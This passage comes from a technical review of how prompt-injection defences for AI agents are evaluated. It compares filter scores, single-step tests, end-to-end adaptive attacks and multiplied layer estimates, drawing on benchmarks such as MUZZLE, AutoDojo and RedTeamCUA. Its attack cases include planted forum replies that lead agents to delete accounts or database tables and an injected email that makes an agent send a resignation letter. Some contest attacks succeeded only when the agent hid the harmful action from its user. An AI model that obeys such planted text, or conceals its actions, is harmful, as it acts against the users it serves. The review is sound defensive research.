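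Attack sets should therefore be refreshed as they age, and single-step testing makes that easier. An adaptive search may need a very large number of attempts. Ghosh and colleagues found such methods impractical on their research assistant because every attempt required a slow and expensive run. With a prepared context, each attempt needs only one model output.

### Filters scored on labelled text

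Some agents use an injection filter, a classifier that checks incoming text for suspected attacks before it reaches the agent's model. Evaluators usually test the filter alone, by giving it inputs already labelled as malicious or harmless and comparing its outputs with the labels. A single-step test of the model has the same design, since it also checks one output for one prepared input without running the whole agent.

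The main results are the detection rate, the share of malicious inputs the filter flags, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it flags. Most filters produce a score, and the evaluator chooses the threshold for flagging an input. A lower threshold increases both rates, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, criticise the practice of choosing a new threshold for each dataset, and they tested a filter on 16 public datasets with a single threshold that kept false positives to at most 1%.

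In *WAInjectBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to web agents, which may read a page as text, as a screenshot or both. They collected 991 malicious texts and 2,022 malicious images from six published attacks, along with 2,707 harmless texts and 948 harmless images of similar kinds for comparison. They tested ten individual filters and two combinations of filters, each of which raises an alarm if any of its filters does.

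| Filter | Input | Malicious inputs flagged | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor, using GPT-4o | Text | 27.7% | 0.1% |
| DataSentinel | Text | 18.2% | 1.1% |
| All five text filters together | Text | 30.8% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o with a detection prompt | Images | 38.1% | 0.2% |
| All five image filters together | Images | 49.8% | 13.8% |

These averages conceal large differences between attacks. For an attack that hides a form field on a web page to collect personal details, PromptArmor flagged 92% of the texts that contained an explicit instruction and none of those that did not. Text filters missed nearly every malicious pop-up, but GPT-4o flagged 75% of the screenshots showing one. When the researchers rewrote one attack's texts without the explicit instructions but with the same intent, PromptArmor's detection rate fell from 70% to 36%.

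A good result on one dataset may not carry over to another. Zhuowen Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 filters on the kind of text that tools return to agents. With false positives held at 1%, PIGuard caught 95% of the attacks in BIPIA, a set of emails, tables and code with planted instructions, but only 2% of those in AgentDojo. Its developers had trained it on 1,116 BIPIA examples. The best filter on both agent benchmarks was trained on none of their attacks, but its training data had a similar format. *MUZZLE* (2026) likewise reports that filters with near-perfect results in their developers' own tests did poorly on pages recorded from real agent runs.

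When the filter is a general language model with a detection prompt, the prompt's wording can largely determine the result. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), four versions of the prompt gave detection rates from 11% to 93% and false positive rates from 1.4% to 18.9%.

### Detected attacks and prevented harm

A filter with a 90% detection rate does not necessarily prevent 90% of the harm, because some attacks, both flagged and missed, would fail even without the filter. The model would ignore them, or the enforcement layer would block the resulting call.

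In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) measured part of this difference by running 210 injections against live models as well as filters. The injections were instructions hidden in documents that the models had to summarise. With no filter, about 41 in every 100 worked on the larger model, Qwen2.5-7B. ProtectAI-v2, a widely used filter, flagged about 32 in every 100, but only about 15 of those would have worked, and another 26 working attacks got past it. The detection rate was thus about twice the reduction in successful attacks. A successful attack could be as mild as getting the model to write its summary in emoji.

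In Biswas's tests, the attacks the filters caught succeeded against the model about as often as those they missed. Another filter might mostly catch crude attacks the model would have ignored, and its detection rate would then overstate its value even more. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) therefore scores filters separately on attacks that succeed against the model and attacks that fail.

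The false alarm rate for individual inputs also understates the harm that false alarms do. Liu and colleagues estimate that if their combined text filter wrongly flags 2.5% of individual comments, it will wrongly flag about 15.5% of pages, because an average page in their data has nearly seven comments. The estimate assumes that the mistakes are independent. Zhuowen Liu counted the effect on whole tasks instead. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs, including a routine message confirming a password change. If an agent stopped whenever PIGuard raised an alarm, it would fail to finish 59.8% of its tasks even with no attacker.

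## The case for attacking the whole agent

A developer could measure how often an email assistant's filter catches hostile text, how often its model obeys the text that gets through, and which tool calls its permission check blocks, and still not know whether a stranger can obtain a private file. The stranger needs one email that gets past the filter, steers the model and leads to a call the check allows, in the same run. Evaluators who favour end-to-end tests argue that testers should search for such an email as an attacker would, with the real model, tools and permissions in place.

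### Harm from the combination

Hofer, Fischer and Baader argue in *How We Evaluate Model Risk* that nobody can assess a model's risk apart from the agents that run on it. They work for Snyk, which sells security products and benefits if customers believe this, but their examples are easy to check. One test agent, a personnel assistant, has a tool that returns any employee's salary. The tool doesn't check who is asking, so the only protection is an instruction in the prompt not to reveal other people's pay. Without tools, the same model would have no salaries to leak, and if the tool properly checked who was asking, it would matter much less whether the model followed the instruction.

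The b3 benchmark has also been criticised for scoring only the model's next output. This can miss a harmful tool call that comes three steps later, or an agent that reaches the same result through a different tool.

*MUZZLE*, an automated system that searches for attacks on web agents, shows how much can change after the first step. The table gives some of its results, with five runs per row. "Started" counts every run in which the agent began pursuing the attacker's goal, including those it finished.

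| Attacker's goal | Model | Harness | Started | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's forum account | GPT-4o | BrowserUse | 5 | 1 |
| Delete the user's forum account | GPT-4.1 | BrowserUse | 4 | 4 |
| Add a stranger to a code project | GPT-4o | BrowserUse | 4 | 2 |
| Add a stranger to a code project | GPT-4o | Agent-E | 4 | 4 |

GPT-4o attempted account deletion slightly more often than GPT-4.1 but succeeded much less often, because it usually abandoned the attack partway through and returned to the user's task.

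In the last two rows, only the harness differs. Agent-E divides the work between a planner and a second component that operates the browser. The planner receives only the success or failure of each step, so it can't detect that an attacker has taken over the browsing. BrowserUse reasons and acts in one loop, and the model sometimes recovered in that setup. Five runs are too few to estimate these rates well, but the explanation is plausible, and no test of GPT-4o alone could have revealed it.

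Some of the attacks also crossed from one application to another. An agent browsing classified adverts read a planted reply, logged in to a separate database tool with the user's stored password, and deleted a table of orders. The attack worked in two of five runs and required a model that would follow the instructions in the reply, a browser that could reach both sites, and a stored password that the task didn't need.

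An attack's chance of success also depends on the user's request. *AutoDojo* tested an agent built on GPT-4o-mini and protected by the filter PIGuard. Attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user specified the action and all its details, and 54.2% when the user told the agent to do whatever an outside text said, such as the tasks on a to-do list. In the second case, the attacker can write the injection as another item of ordinary data, which a filter looking for suspicious instructions is likely to let through.

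### Why the search needs a live target

To improve an attack, an attacker has to see what the last version did. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this process for the company's browser agent. A language model trained as an attacker writes an injection. A simulator runs the agent on the injection and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, which the attacker uses to write the next version. The attacker found injections that could lead the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent read a planted email and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead.

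Component tests remove some or all of this feedback. In an assume-compromise test, no model reads the attack, so the attacker has nothing to revise. Replay produces the same recorded output whatever the attacker writes. A single-step test lets the attacker revise the text against a live model, but the attacker can't learn that a filter removes certain phrasings or that the permission check would allow a different tool.

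*AutoDojo* sends every version of an attack through the whole defended agent. Its attacker sees only whether the attack worked and isn't told which defence is present. Six rounds of revision per target raised the success rate against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini from 0% to 28%.

End-to-end testers can still use single-step tests to search for attacks quickly, then measure the result in a live run. The test system that Hofer and colleagues built pauses the agent when it reaches the planted text, tries one version of the attack, then rewinds and tries the next from the same point. The agent then runs to completion with the best version. *MUZZLE* similarly screens its attacks on the model alone, in a prepared context, before it places one on a website.

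### When researchers adapt the attack

CAISI's experiment with the UK AI Security Institute, published in January 2025, was an early measurement of how much adapting attacks can matter. New attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81% on tasks the testers hadn't used to develop them, so the rise doesn't come from tuning the attacks to the test tasks. The same attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and Slack settings, and CAISI concluded that real attackers may succeed without detailed knowledge of the setting they are attacking. The experiment covered only one model, which is now old, and today's models may resist those particular attacks.

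CAISI also found that an average success rate can hide the results that matter most. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time across five goals, and more often when testers could repeat them, but the rates for individual goals varied widely. Because the goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files for ransom, a low success rate for the ransom attack could matter more than a high rate for the email.

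*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test, in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work from three kinds of automated search and a contest with more than 500 human participants. The original evaluations of most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. On a selected subset of cases, the fixed attacks never succeeded, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

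Some of those defences protect chatbots from their own users, so the study isn't only about agents. The defences relied on prompts, training, filters or hidden checks on the model's behaviour, and none restricted actions in ordinary code, as CaMeL does. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that systems like CaMeL need equally strong tests. It proposes an attacker who knows the security policy, tries to forge the labels that mark data as trusted, and tries to trick the user into approving harmful actions.

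*AutoDojo* offers some early evidence on that question. Its attacks more than doubled the success rate against DRIFT on GPT-4o-mini, though only from 2.6% to 6.4%. DRIFT restricts actions but also consults a language model. CaMeL tracks where data came from, which rewording an attack doesn't change. So the case for adaptive testing is strongest where a defence depends on a model's judgement. Where code enforces the policy, the more likely weakness is a mistake in the policy, which an assume-compromise test can also find.

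*MUZZLE* compared its own attacks with the fixed templates from WASP in three web applications, with ten runs in each. Its attacks succeeded in 86.7% of runs and the templates in 20%. The researchers had chosen goals that *MUZZLE* had already achieved, which favours its attacks. In the original search against GPT-4o in BrowserUse, the agent took up the attacker's goal in 43 of 55 runs (five for each of 11 pairs of task and goal) and completed it in 18. The comparison is therefore good evidence that fixed templates miss attacks that exist, but it doesn't reliably show how often attacks on a new target would succeed.

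Part of the advantage comes from choosing where to put the attack, a stage that a single-step test skips. *MUZZLE* first monitors the agent doing its ordinary task, then ranks the parts of each page that the agent reads. On a busy forum, new posts moved out of view before the agent saw them, but it did see replies to existing posts.

### What a 0.5% success rate means

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and showed no sign of it in its final message to the user.

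The contest was not quite end-to-end. Each participant controlled one passage in a conversation that the organisers had prepared, and in some scenarios a language model generated the tools' outputs. The live model then continued the conversation for a single turn, which could include several rounds of tool calls.

A rate of 0.5% per attempt does not measure a determined attacker's chance of success, because the attempts include beginners' first tries and drafts that participants never submitted for judging. Dividing the successes by the about 68,000 submitted attacks, instead of by all attempts, raises the overall rate from 3.2% to 12.8% for the same models and attacks.

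An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. That calculation is unreliable, because attackers learn from their failures and some scenarios are much harder than others. Counting the scenarios in which anyone succeeded is more informative. Participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. They might have beaten more scenarios in a longer contest, because successes against every model kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate as attempts continued.

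Participants had some advantages over a real stranger, since they could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability within a single turn. That claim is too strong, because the rates average over all participants, and a skilled attacker with the same information could do far better than average.

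The ranking of the models is more reliable than the rates. Most models faced between 130 and 160 participants, who didn't know which model was which. When the researchers reran attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, they worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such contests for comparing models that already resist known attacks.

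### Cost and expiry

Adaptive end-to-end testing is expensive. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* tested fixed attacks on 420 cases but adaptive ones on only 40, because running every adaptive attack on every case would have cost too much.

Supporters reply that a small search often finds a working attack. *AutoDojo* needed only six rounds per target, and a representative *MUZZLE* run took about 15 minutes, with more than a third of that time spent starting and resetting the test websites. This answers the objection only when the search succeeds, because a developer who finds nothing in six rounds has learned little about whether an attacker could succeed in 600.

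The results can also become outdated when the model changes. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it trained against an automated attacker called GPT-Red, failed the company's hardest direct prompt injection test one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. An old result can therefore make a new model look much worse than it is. An update could also introduce a weakness that the old result would not show.

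Supporters of attacking the whole agent test repeatedly. OpenAI trains its browser agent against the attacks it finds, then searches for new ones. Hofer and colleagues give their scores version numbers and expect to need stronger attackers over time, because attack success rates near zero can't distinguish one good model from another.

### What a failed search proves

If testers attack an agent for a month and fail, they haven't shown that it is secure. Nasr and colleagues say that an evaluation can at most fail to break a defence, and Hofer and colleagues call their own scores a lower bound on risk.

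Component tests have the same limit. Hofer and colleagues compare this to cryptography, where a system counts as more secure if the best known attack takes more resources. On that view, a failed search for attacks is useful evidence when the testers report how hard they tried and what their attacker could see. A successful attack is useful evidence even without those details, because it shows that the particular agent can cause the harm.

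### Thousands of attacks, a few ideas

A large number of attacks can make a test look more thorough than it was. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in attacks that developers collect to train their models. The researchers ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three kinds of attack that neither had seen.

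PISmith's attacks, the larger collection, produced the weaker defence. The strongest of the new attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time against the model trained on them, compared with 27.5% against the model trained on the smaller collection. The larger collection also produced the weaker defence in two of the other three set-ups, which used a different training method, a different model or both.

Only one of these differences is large. Each test had 40 tasks, and in one set-up the gap was 19 hijacked tasks against 11, but in the other three it was only one or two tasks. Zorz (2026) adds in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers had picked tasks on which simple attacks already worked. The rates therefore describe tasks already known to be vulnerable.

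The evidence for repetition itself is more direct. He and colleagues used a language model to describe how each attack misleads the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They measured how well the techniques in each attacker's collection explained a set of unseen attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.2 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stopped improving after the early stages. An attacker that earned extra reward for new techniques reached about 0.6. Language models wrote the descriptions and did the grading, so the exact scores should be read with some caution.

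The study is about training data, but the same problem affects measurement. In the public contest, one family of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Counting them as 63 separate discoveries would exaggerate how much of the problem the contest had explored. Testers can address this by reporting how many techniques they tried as well as how many attacks. *AutoPI* (2026), another automated attacker, is explicitly designed to vary its techniques.

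### Finding the part to fix

Bazinska and colleagues object that a leaked file doesn't show which part of the agent failed, but a recording of the run can help identify it. After a failed attack, *MUZZLE* checks whether the planted text reached the model's context. It rewrites the attack if the model received the text but didn't act on it, and tries another place on the site if the text never arrived. Developers can use the same information to see which defence stopped an attack. OpenAI also uses records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring and the safeguards around the model.

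However, a recording covers only what happened. If the filter removes the stranger's email, the run doesn't show whether the model would have obeyed it or whether the permission check would have blocked the call. To find out, the tester has to switch the filter off or test the later parts directly.

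## The case for testing parts and combining the results

An end-to-end test can leave the later parts of an agent untested, so some evaluators use different tests to answer different questions. They test each part and report each result separately before combining the results into an estimate of the risk.

### The chance of harm as a product

For the stranger to get the private file from the email assistant, the attack has to succeed at every stage of the same run. The chance of this is a product:

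chance of harm = (chance that the attack reaches the model) × (chance that the model proposes the action, given that the attack reached it) × (chance that the enforcement layer allows the action, given both)

In an invented example, a stranger sends 1,000 hostile emails, and 60% get past the filter, so the model reads 600. It proposes a call to forward the file in response to 5% of those, which makes 30 calls. The permission check allows 10% of the calls, so the agent forwards the file three times. The chance of harm per email is 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.003, or 0.3%.

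The developer can estimate the first number by running sample emails through the mailbox search and the filter, the second with a single-step test, and the third with an assume-compromise test. The developer can also use the separate numbers to see where an improvement would help and which tests to repeat after a change. For instance, a new model doesn't change how many emails get past the filter, so the developer doesn't need to measure that again.

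The formula is true by definition and doesn't assume that the parts fail independently, but measuring the right quantities is difficult. The third number concerns the calls this model makes after reading this attack, whereas in an assume-compromise test like the one in *Parallax*, the tester writes the calls. The check may do better or worse on the model's calls if the model words them differently.

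Running the live agent with and without its enforcement layer gives a more accurate estimate. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports this comparison for Progent, a system that checks each tool call against permission rules. Attacks on an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% of the time with it. The ratio suggests that Progent let through about 16% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, provided it didn't change what the model did earlier in the run.

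### Blocked actions and permitted ones

If ordinary code blocks every attempt to forward a file outside the company, the third number is zero, and so is the product. The developer therefore doesn't need to measure the model to assess this action. But they have to establish the zero from the code's logic, because testing a sample of calls can't prove that the code would block all of them.

Now suppose the user asks the assistant to answer her mail, so the check has to allow replies. The stranger's email asks for a reply containing the contents of the private file. If the check allows every reply and the invented numbers for the filter and the model stay the same, the chance of harm is 0.6 × 0.05 × 1, or 3%. That is ten times the risk in the first example, and only the filter and the model limit it. Live-model tests are most informative for permitted actions like this one. Halving the rate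 at which the model obeys would halve the risk from replies and leave the risk from forwarding at zero.

The developer therefore has to do the calculation separately for each action that could cause the harm. Completely blocking forwarding doesn't protect the file if the assistant can still paste it into a reply.

### When the separate results don't multiply

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual way to estimate how often an attack gets past layered defences, which is to multiply the layers' miss rates. This is valid only if the layers fail independently, and they might not for several reasons.

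The same text can influence both the model and a checker that is itself a language model. The stranger's email might claim that the user has already approved the transfer. If the model copies that claim into the tool call, the checker reads it too. In the first example, the check allowed 10% of harmful calls. If it allowed half of the harmful calls caused by this email, the chance of harm would be 1.5% instead of 0.3%.

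Checkers can also fail on the same cases when nobody is trying to fool them. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested checkers on 560 agent actions that they should have blocked. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4% of the actions, and a language model acting as a judge missed 10.5%. Both missed the same 1.3% of the actions, close to the 1.4% predicted by multiplying their miss rates. But when two judges each missed 10.5%, they both missed the same 5.2% of the actions, compared with a predicted 1.1%.

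Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact correction for two layers that receive the same input. If the layers miss attacks at rates p and q, and r is the correlation between their misses, then

chance that both miss = p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

With no correlation, this reduces to simple multiplication. For Yang's two judges, r comes to about 0.43.

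Using judges from different companies made little difference in Yang's data. Some actions were hard for every judge, which explains between 32% and 62% of the overlap by Yang's estimates. The good result for combining rules with a judge rests on seven shared misses, too few to establish independence. On a set of risky commands collected by another team, rule-and-judge pairs fell about midway between independence and complete overlap.

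Attackers create a different problem because they choose what to send. Suppose a tester writes 20 emails, the filter lets 10 through, and the model would obey 2 of the 20 if it read them all. Multiplying the averages gives a 5% chance of success, regardless of whether the filter catches those two emails. If it catches both, none of the 20 works, but if it lets both through, an attacker who discovers this will send only them and could succeed every time.

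Testing each layer against attacks written for it doesn't solve this, because the email that gets past the filter may not be the one that manipulates the model. Alotaibi and Ahmed, who studied safeguards for chatbots, distinguish between showing that attackers can defeat each safeguard separately and showing that one prompt defeats them all. Neither finding gives the success rate against the assembled system, where one layer may change the text the next one receives.

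Failures also cluster by task. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the middle number in the chain directly. They replayed AgentDojo runs up to the point where the agent first read an injection, then let the live model continue several times from there. On the banking tasks, Qwen3-8B without reasoning usually did the same thing on every repeat. It obeyed the injection 97% of the time on average from points where it had obeyed in the original run, and 6% of the time from the others.

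Suppose a model always obeys in half of an agent's tasks and never in the other half, and a check has to permit the harmful action in half of the tasks. Multiplying the averages suggests that the harmful action goes through in 25% of tasks. The true rate is 50% if the two halves are the same tasks, and zero if they don't overlap. Testers can avoid this error by multiplying the results within each task and then averaging across tasks. They can also record the live model's calls and replay them through the check, instead of using handwritten ones.

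### A small model combined with coded policies

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, combined measurements of a model with separate tests of defences. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small open model, to summarise documents containing an instruction to make a harmless tool call. They tried six kinds of attack, with and without a warning in the prompt, and took 24 samples of each combination.

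Without the warning, the model obeyed the third of the six kinds half the time and none of the others more than 21% of the time. The researchers had expected the kinds to form a scale from weak to strong. With 24 samples, the true rate for the third kind could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 69%. The warning had no detectable effect. The model obeyed in 20 of 144 samples without it and 18 of 144 with it.

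They then put the measured rates into a simulation with 13 tasks, in which real code carried out the tool calls and enforced the policies. If the attacker used the best kind of attack, the estimated chance that the model would obey at least once was 86.1% after three attempts and 99.6% after ten. The ten-attempt estimate fell to 93.6% if the attacker sent the same prompt every time, because repeated samples of one prompt tend to give the same result.

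The table shows the estimated chance that the attack achieved its goal, including the effect of each defence.

| Defence | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.9% | 87.0% | 99.8% |
| Marked untrusted text plus a detector | 18.6% | 45.9% | 86.5% |
| List of allowed tools | 43.0% | 74.2% | 84.4% |
| Strict checks on each call's arguments | 15.6% | 26.6% | 30.7% |
| Permissions limited to the user's task | 4.2% | 6.8% | 7.7% |

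The second row depends on values the researchers assumed. They hadn't measured the effect of marking untrusted text, so they used the rates for the prompt warning, and they assumed the detector catches 60% of attacks. They also treated each attempt as an independent 60% chance of detection, which largely produces the 86.5%. If the detector gave the same verdict on the same text every time, an attacker who kept resending one randomly chosen text could succeed at most 40% of the time.

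The last row is more reliable, partly because the researchers derived the permissions from the same list of authorised actions that they used to score the attacks. The policy was therefore unlikely to be wrong, whereas a real developer could easily leave something out. The remaining successful attacks come from a single task, in which the attacker asks for a false statement in a report that the user did ask the agent to write. The policy permits this action, so only the model's behaviour determines whether the attack works. One task in 13 is 7.7%, so further attempts can't raise the rate.

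Aljumaily and colleagues did not keep the raw samples from the obedience test, so they reconstructed the counts from printed percentages. They also ran the 13 tasks with live models, and the combined estimates were much closer to the live results for some defences than for others.

### Fixed checks and sampled behaviour

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports results for code and results for models in separate rows and never averages them. It presents a gate, written in ordinary code, that checks the parts of a tool call separately. For example, the gate might let a coding agent use a file path from an error log as a path, but it won't let the word "approved" in the same log fill the field that records whether a human approved the action. The gate also checks what a proposed change would do and whether the call should happen at all, so an attacker can't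 cause harm by making the agent repeat a permitted action.

Some of the tests use fixed cases and no model. In one group of 50, the gate stopped all 38 unauthorised proposals and accepted the other 12. Another ten cases involved incorrect use of permissions, such as using the same one twice, and none caused an action to run twice. A developer can rerun such tests after each change to the code.

Other tests sample what models propose before the gate acts. In one set, open models chose an unauthorised action 196 times out of 300, and none of those actions ran. Adding a policy to the prompt reduced the number to 67. These rates can't be used directly in the chain for an ordinary agent, because the test gave the model a choice between an authorised action and an unauthorised one. In 240 cases where models wrote their own calls, they proposed 45 unauthorised values and 16 unauthorised calls.

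Santos-Grueiro also ran live agents on 400 coding tasks. No unauthorised action got past the gate, and the agents completed 231 tasks safely. Of the rest, 73 failed because the software couldn't parse the model's output, 61 because the proposed change never received authorisation, and 35 because the agent made an authorised change that didn't solve the problem. An evaluation that recorded only whether harm occurred would have counted all 169 failures as safe, including the 73 with unreadable output, which provide no evidence about whether the gate works.

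The result of zero covers only actions that ran without authority under the policy. If the policy itself approves a harmful change, the gate lets it through and the test doesn't count it as a failure. The test also doesn't cover actions that reach the outside world without passing through the gate.

### A draft benchmark with layered methods

Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) at China Mobile propose a broader combination of tests in *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents*. They published it in July 2026 as an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft is a first version and not a standard. It expires in January 2027 and, according to its own text, should be cited only as work in progress.

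The draft starts with fixed tests of the model alone, then adds injection tests on the channels through which text reaches the agent, such as search results and messages from other agents. Simulations of long tasks then show whether a planted instruction persists in memory or spreads from one step to the next. Testers also audit the tools and the sandbox to see whether they stop unauthorised operations. Finally, a team attacks the agent using methods that adapt to its defences. Under the draft, an evaluation is incomplete if it leaves out any part of the chain from input to execution, including memory.

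Han and colleagues combine the results by averaging. The draft has 55 measures in four groups, and each measure is the percentage of test cases the agent passes. The evaluator takes a weighted average within each group, then a weighted average of the four group averages. A score of 80 or more falls in the low-risk range.

An average behaves differently from a product. With equal weights, an agent that scored 100 in three groups and 20 in the fourth would average 80, even if the fourth contained the one weakness an attacker needed. The draft partly guards against this by also requiring that a low-risk agent have no medium- or high-risk defects. The average can also be too low, since a model that is easy to steer lowers the score even when code blocks every harmful action it might propose.

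## Whether results for the parts predict results for the whole agent

Multiplying the results for separate parts gives the right risk only if each result also holds in the running agent. Researchers can check this by testing the same agent in more than one way, and the few who have done so found that partial tests can overstate or understate the risk. An agent placed on a page containing an attack may obey it, but in a full run the same agent might never find the page, or might start the attacker's task and fail to finish. The partial test then overstates the agent's current risk. A model that refuses a harmful request in a plain conversation may accept it partway through an agent's work, in which case testing the model alone understates the risk.

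### The same attacks from two starting points

*RedTeamCUA* has the most direct comparison. Its agents operate a virtual Linux computer connected to copies of a forum, a file-sharing site and a chat service. The user asks for an ordinary task, such as installing a software package described in a forum post. The attacker can write only where any user of the site could, and the planted text presents a harmful action as a necessary first step.

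The researchers ran 50 of the benchmark's 864 tasks in two settings, one where the agent started on the injected page and one where it had to find the page itself. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Agent | Placed at the injected page | Started from the beginning |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 46% | 10% |
| Operator, checks bypassed | 94% | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 50% |

Operator is an OpenAI agent that asks the user to confirm critical actions and pauses when it detects a possible injection. The first row applies if the user stops the attack whenever one of these checks interrupts it. The second applies if the user is inattentive and lets the agent continue every time.

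The gap is probably real, but the choice of tasks exaggerates it. The researchers picked these 50 because attacks on them had succeeded most often across agents in the first setting. On all 864 tasks in that setting, the rates were only 8%, 31% and 43%. Some of the 50 probably had high success rates partly by luck, so even repeating the test from the same page might have given lower rates. Operator's rate fell by 36 percentage points on the selected tasks, which would be impossible if it had started at 8%.

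### How the attacks failed

The researchers then inspected the full runs by hand, including runs of four later Claude models, and recorded how each one ended.

| Agent | Never reached the page | Tried but didn't finish | Ignored the injection | Detected the injection | Stopped by a check | Ended suddenly | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 33 | 0 | 5 |
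| Operator, checks bypassed | 11 | 2 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

The row for Claude Opus 4.5 covers 46 tasks. The counts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 add up to 47, although its published success rate is 30 out of 50.

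*RedTeamCUA* attributes the difference between the two settings largely to the agents' limited ability. That explanation fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which never found the page or couldn't finish the attacker's task in 22 of its 25 failed attacks. It fits Operator less well. With the checks bypassed, Operator ignored the injection in 16 of the 29 failed attacks. When the checks were on, they stopped 33 of the 45 attacks that failed.

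The counts also allow a rough test of the chain formula. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the page in 35 of 50 tasks, and when a script placed it there, the attack succeeded on every task. Multiplying the two rates gives a predicted success rate of 70%, but the measured rate was 50%. For Operator with the checks bypassed, the same calculation gives 73%, but the measured rate was 42%. How the researchers selected the tasks could explain some of the shortfall. The agents may also respond differently when they reach a page through their own steps, because their context then contains a longer history.

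Lack of ability mattered much less for the later models. With Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, attacks succeeded in 83% of tasks, and only three failures came from the agent getting lost or not finishing. With Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026, no failures had those causes. In half the tasks it identified the injection in its reasoning and continued with the user's request, and in the other half the attack succeeded. Both models are now several releases old, so these rates aren't estimates for current agents.

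### Attacks that fail because the agent can't finish them

If an email assistant tries to upload a private file for an attacker but can't use the upload form, an end-to-end test records a failed attack, just as it would if the assistant had refused.

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens to web agents. The researchers planted instructions in posts and issue reports on copies of Reddit and GitLab, then recorded whether the agent left the user's task to follow them and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. The agent built on OpenAI's o1 began following the instructions in 86% of cases and achieved the attacker's goal in 17%. The rates were 50% and 4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 23% and 1% for GPT-4o. The abstract describes the agents' frequent failure to complete the attacks as "security by incompetence".

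The agent that followed instructions most often also completed the largest share of the attacks it started, about one in five. Each of the other four agents completed at most one in 14. Evtimov and colleagues warn that more capable agents could therefore be more vulnerable if developers don't add suitable protections. However, the agents also used different harnesses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model.

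The same problem can affect capable agents. *The Agent in the Middle* (2026) examines whether attacks on web software still work when they pass through an AI agent. The attacks could produce 44 harmful consequences in the baseline set-up, and 38 to 40 of these still occurred when the requests went through Claude Code, Codex or Grok Build. Errors in carrying out the requests prevented the other four to six. Similar errors disrupted legitimate tasks, which the agents completed 76% to 83% of the time. The researchers saw no benefit from agents selectively rejecting the malicious requests.

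Their method suggests that when a test has a low attack success rate, it is useful to also report how often the agent completes legitimate tasks of similar difficulty. If the agent usually fails those too, the low rate is weak evidence that it resists attacks.

### Other reasons for a low success rate

An attack may have failed because of a lack of ability, because the agent didn't need to read the planted text, or because the text was unconvincing.

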